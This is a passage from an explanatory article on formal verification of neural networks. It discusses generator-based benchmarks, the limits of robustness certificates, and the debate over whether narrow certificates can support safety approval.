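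Three of the competition's main benchmarks work this way:

- In the distribution-shift benchmark, a generator takes a handwritten digit and numbers that describe a shearing of the image, and a classifier has to keep its answer. Six tools solved all 72 problems, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples.
- In cGAN, a generator draws a road scene with a vehicle at a given distance, using four more numbers for the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the estimate has to be close to the given value. The winner proved 8 of 21 problems and refuted 12.
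- In LinearizeNN, a generator draws the view from a taxiing aircraft, based on its position, its heading and two numbers for the surroundings. A controller steers by that view, and its output has to stay near a simple linear formula. Nine tools solved all 60 problems, with 59 proofs.

Ordinary certificates cover versions of a single photograph, a limit that learned generators can remove. A proof in LinearizeNN covers every position and heading in a region and all the images the generator produces for them. The verifier also handles only four inputs, far fewer than the number of pixels.

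The proof covers only the images g(z) that the generator can produce. If the generator was trained only on dry taxiways, there may be no z that produces a wet one with reflections, and the proof then doesn't apply on a rainy day, however wide the range of z. The generator may also smooth away fine textures that real cameras record and that affect the controller.

The generator may also draw pictures that no camera would record, and a counterexample among them is weak evidence about the real system. In cGAN, the generator may also draw a vehicle at the wrong distance. If it is given a distance of 10 meters but draws the vehicle at 12, a correct estimate of 12 may count as a violation. If the other network estimates 10 meters for that picture, the property holds although both networks are wrong. A proof therefore establishes that the two networks agree, and someone still has to compare the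 generated pictures with real ones.

Where a formula exists, it avoids these problems. Durand and colleagues make this point about earlier work that represents 3D changes with a learned model. They call that approach very efficient, but note that it changes the network and does not use formulas that may be available. Their own formula for camera movement has a different limit, since it assumes the scene is flat when the camera changes position.

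### What a set of certificates leaves out

Even many successful proofs cover only the features that somebody thought to include, and a list can easily miss one, like the teal that Mozumder and colleagues' tool found. The proofs can also miss combinations of features. Durand and colleagues varied the six camera movements one at a time, but a real camera can make all six at once. Dividing each range into ten parts would give a million combinations to check for every image.

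Most inputs also never get a certificate. The 1,134 proofs about fire intensity apply to recorded backgrounds, and the next flight produces new ones. If the recordings were a random sample of future backgrounds, the property would hold for about 56% of those, give or take 2 percentage points. But this is a statistical estimate, and it fails if the aircraft flies over a different landscape. One proof takes almost four minutes, which is too slow to verify every new crop in flight.

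Verifiers can avoid this problem for networks with few inputs. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance benchmark, has five inputs that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. Its properties cover whole regions of possible encounters instead of versions of one recorded encounter, but nobody can specify the set of all runway photographs this way. Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, proving the property in 139 of them.

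Choosing the range requires judgment. The correct answer may change within a range that is too wide, as when a 6 turns into a 9, while a range that is too narrow may leave out the cases that matter most. Refaeli and colleagues set the lowest fire intensity at a level that the network already classified correctly in simulations. This excludes fires too faint to recognize, but the proofs don't cover any fires below that level, even though the system is meant to detect fires early.

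A network that returned the same high score for every image would satisfy both of the properties Refaeli and colleagues define, because its score would never fall as the fire got stronger and blur would never reduce it below τ. It would also be useless, because it would raise an alert everywhere. Refaeli and colleagues prevent this by setting τ from the rate of false alarms on flights without fires, which is an ordinary test of accuracy.

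### Is a narrow guarantee worth having?

In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) defend certificates for ε-balls, although real attackers need not stay inside them. They consider robustness to such small changes a minimal requirement for using a network where security is critical, and they point to growing evidence that it has other benefits.

The argument from safety engineering is that a guarantee must be specific to be useful. Durand and colleagues write that regulated industries need formal guarantees for foreseeable operating conditions. Engineers describe these conditions in an operational design domain, a statement of where and how a system is supposed to work. They can match a certificate for "camera turned by up to 1 degree" to one entry in that statement, but they can't do this with a high score on a general robustness test. The manufacturer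 Collins Aerospace makes a related case for its competition benchmark on predicting how long aircraft parts will last, calling checks of correctness and robustness a crucial step toward showing that a network has no unintended functions.

Critics reply that the guarantees are still too far from real conditions. *Position* argues that certified robustness does not yet imply model security, and that the field has a long way to go before certificates are ready for widespread use in securing AI. It calls for better research and predicts that certificates will have real benefits in high-stakes uses if the problems can be solved. Some researchers who build certificates share part of the criticism. Durand and colleagues say that existing methods cover only a narrow subset of the changes that can affect an image. Refaeli and colleagues write that verification needs more work before it can become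 part of normal development, partly because industrial networks are often larger than theirs.

The case for a minimal requirement is strongest when a network fails it, because one real counterexample within the expected range of brightness or camera angle is a good reason not to use the network, whatever else it does well. A missing proof is much harder to act on. If a regulator demanded certificates for a 1-degree turn, the runway classifier would have them for 1% of its test images, and the regulator could not tell how many of the missing certificates were due to the network and how many to the verifier. For now, the critics seem right that such certificates can't serve as a general test for approving networks.

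Counterexamples can still be useful during development. Refaeli and colleagues use them to identify which backgrounds cause failures, then add similar examples and retrain the network. But ordinary testing could probably have found most of the failures involving fire intensity, since only one number varies and the network is small. Testing could not have supplied the 1,134 proofs about intensity or the 548 about blur, which still depend on how well one network imitates the sensor.
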